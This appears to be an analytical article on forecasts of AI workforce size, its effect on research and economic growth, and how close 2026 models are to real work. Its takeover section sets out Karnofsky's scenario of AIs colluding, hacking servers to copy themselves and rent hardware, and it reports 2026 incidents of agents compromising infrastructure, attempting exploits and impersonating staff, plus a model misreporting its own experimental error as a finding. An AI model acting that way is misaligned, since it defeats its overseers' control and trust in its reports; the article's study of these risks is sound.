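*α* is the share of tasks that AIs can do, and *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The formula applies when *σ* is below 1, meaning that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 2. If AIs can also do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times the human staff, because people can concentrate on the remaining 10% while AIs do as much of the other work as is needed.

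With 10,000 human researchers, the same model gives these capacities:

| AI researchers (human-equivalents) | Research capacity (human-equivalents) | Multiple of the human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 270,000 | 27 |
| 5 million | 860,000 | 86 |
| 100 million | 990,000 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 1 million | 100 |

Aschenbrenner's workforce has 20 times as many AIs as Dean's for early 2027, but only 15% more research capacity. Raising the share of tasks AIs can do from 90% to 99% lifts the limit from 100 times the staff to 10,000 times. The 90% and 0.5 are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for AI research. But for any values like these, whether there are 5 million or 100 million researchers matters much less than which tasks still need a person.

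### Putting hundreds of millions to work

The number of AI workers matters more for economic growth, because most work produces goods and services rather than new ideas. For example, a translation agency with twice as many translators can translate twice as many documents.

If they could do any job, the frontier agents Li and Bye estimate would add 4% to 20% to the world's labour by the end of 2027. In the standard textbook formula, with labour earning about 60% of income and everything else held fixed, that would raise world output by 2% to 12%. Even 12% is only about four years of normal growth, so the number of agents has to keep multiplying to transform growth. New agent capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the agents would match the world's 3.5 billion workers between spring 2029 and autumn 2030.

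A critic who worked through Karnofsky's post in 2022 doubted that anyone could use so many workers so quickly. The critic imagined giving a trading firm's manager 100, 1,000 or a million new staff. The manager would first need to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy. A million drones watching over a city might be easy to direct, but even a thousand office workers have to do things in the right order without getting in each other's way.

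The critic also wondered what all these desk workers would do. Inventions become products only after people have built prototypes, found components, run trials, satisfied regulators and won customers. Drug companies take 10 to 15 years to do this, while the critic expected the first company with human-level AI to keep its lead for 6 to 24 months. The critic also expected rivals to spend that time lobbying against the company, and thought governments might take over the hardware for military work.

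The critic saw several ways around these problems. Research may split up easily enough to need little management, companies will have years of practice with weaker AIs, and more capable AIs could supervise the rest. A company with valuable inventions could also raise money long before it had anything to sell.

How serious the management problem is depends on who employs the agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Li and Bye's 140 million to 700 million full-time equivalents would come to less than one for each of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, so people could direct them much as OpenAI's researchers already do. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI already does work they once handed to a coworker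 or contractor.

A single company with Aschenbrenner's 100 million AI researchers would have a much bigger problem. They would work as many hours as 420 million people on a 40-hour week, or 42,000 for each employee if the company had a human staff of 10,000. Other AIs would have to do almost all of the managing. The objection is therefore stronger against Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky, who put the whole AI population inside one company, than against a forecast for the world economy.

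### Does a takeover need a huge population?

Karnofsky's argument seems to depend more than any other on how many AIs there are. He sets aside superhuman intelligence and asks what AIs with ordinary human skills could do if they all worked together against people. He concludes that they would win by having more workers and more resources, and that a population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's would be enough. Going from 317 million copies to 5 billion takes four doublings, or four years if the company doubles its hardware each year and changes nothing else.

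But AIs trying to seize power wouldn't have to outnumber everybody, since most working-age people are not soldiers or security engineers. Karnofsky notes that several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, which implies that those forces number around 3 million. Dean's 5 million human-equivalents already exceed that.

The critic found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and didn't think it depended on hundreds of millions of copies. Near-identical AIs should be good at predicting one another, which would help even a smaller group act together. The critic added that rival governments might build hardened, secret sites for AI research, which misaligned AIs could later use as a base.

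In an appendix to the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky considers a world where people run very few human-level AIs. That world would still be full of chips that could run many more, which he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. The copies could then recruit human allies, earn money and rent more hardware. To outsiders, this might look like people running a trading business.

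This means the AIs don't need a large population at the start, but they still win by becoming numerous. The story therefore depends on weak security, hardware for rent and copies that earn more than they cost. Karnofsky's copy costs $1 an hour at Davidson's rental price, so an AI earning $50 an hour could pay for itself and 49 others. At the $18 to $45 an hour implied by Li and Bye's revenue figures, it could pay for itself and one other at best. Growth from a single copy would be slow at those higher prices, and its owners would have more time to notice.

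Two incidents in 2026 give some support to the worry about security, and neither required millions of copies. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Epoch AI reports that in October, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation attempted exploits on its website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. However, neither account describes agents trying to build up a population of their own, and OpenAI shut down the service its agents were using for training and restored it with tighter restrictions.

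### How close are 2026 models to being workers?

All three claims assume AIs that can do all or most of a person's job. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its general index of AI capabilities.

In an earlier round of the test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded each model's work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The six models had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

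Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements first. A manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A person checking this work would have to understand the experiment well enough to spot the mistake, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

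The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

Freelance work shows a similar gap, but fast improvement. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on a real freelance project as at least as good as a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 15.8% of projects, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. The best agent reached it on 2.5% when the index came out.

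A success rate of 15.8% means there could be an almost unlimited supply of labour for some projects and none for the rest, so each agent shouldn't be counted as 15.8% of a freelancer. As a rough illustration, if we treat successful projects as the tasks AIs can do and apply the formula for research capacity, again with *σ* at 0.5, unlimited agents would raise total output by at most 41%. That ceiling is the same whether there are 33 million agents or 1.9 billion.

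The closest thing to an AI workforce today is probably inside OpenAI, which says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Until June 2026, its research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By August, the agents ran for about three times as many hours as the researchers worked. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

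High-level planning still accounts for a tiny share of what the agents write, and people decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Each researcher who runs experiments now runs more of them than at any time since the company began keeping records in January 2025. Its computing power has also grown a great deal over that period, so the increase can't all be due to the agents. The company says that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures.
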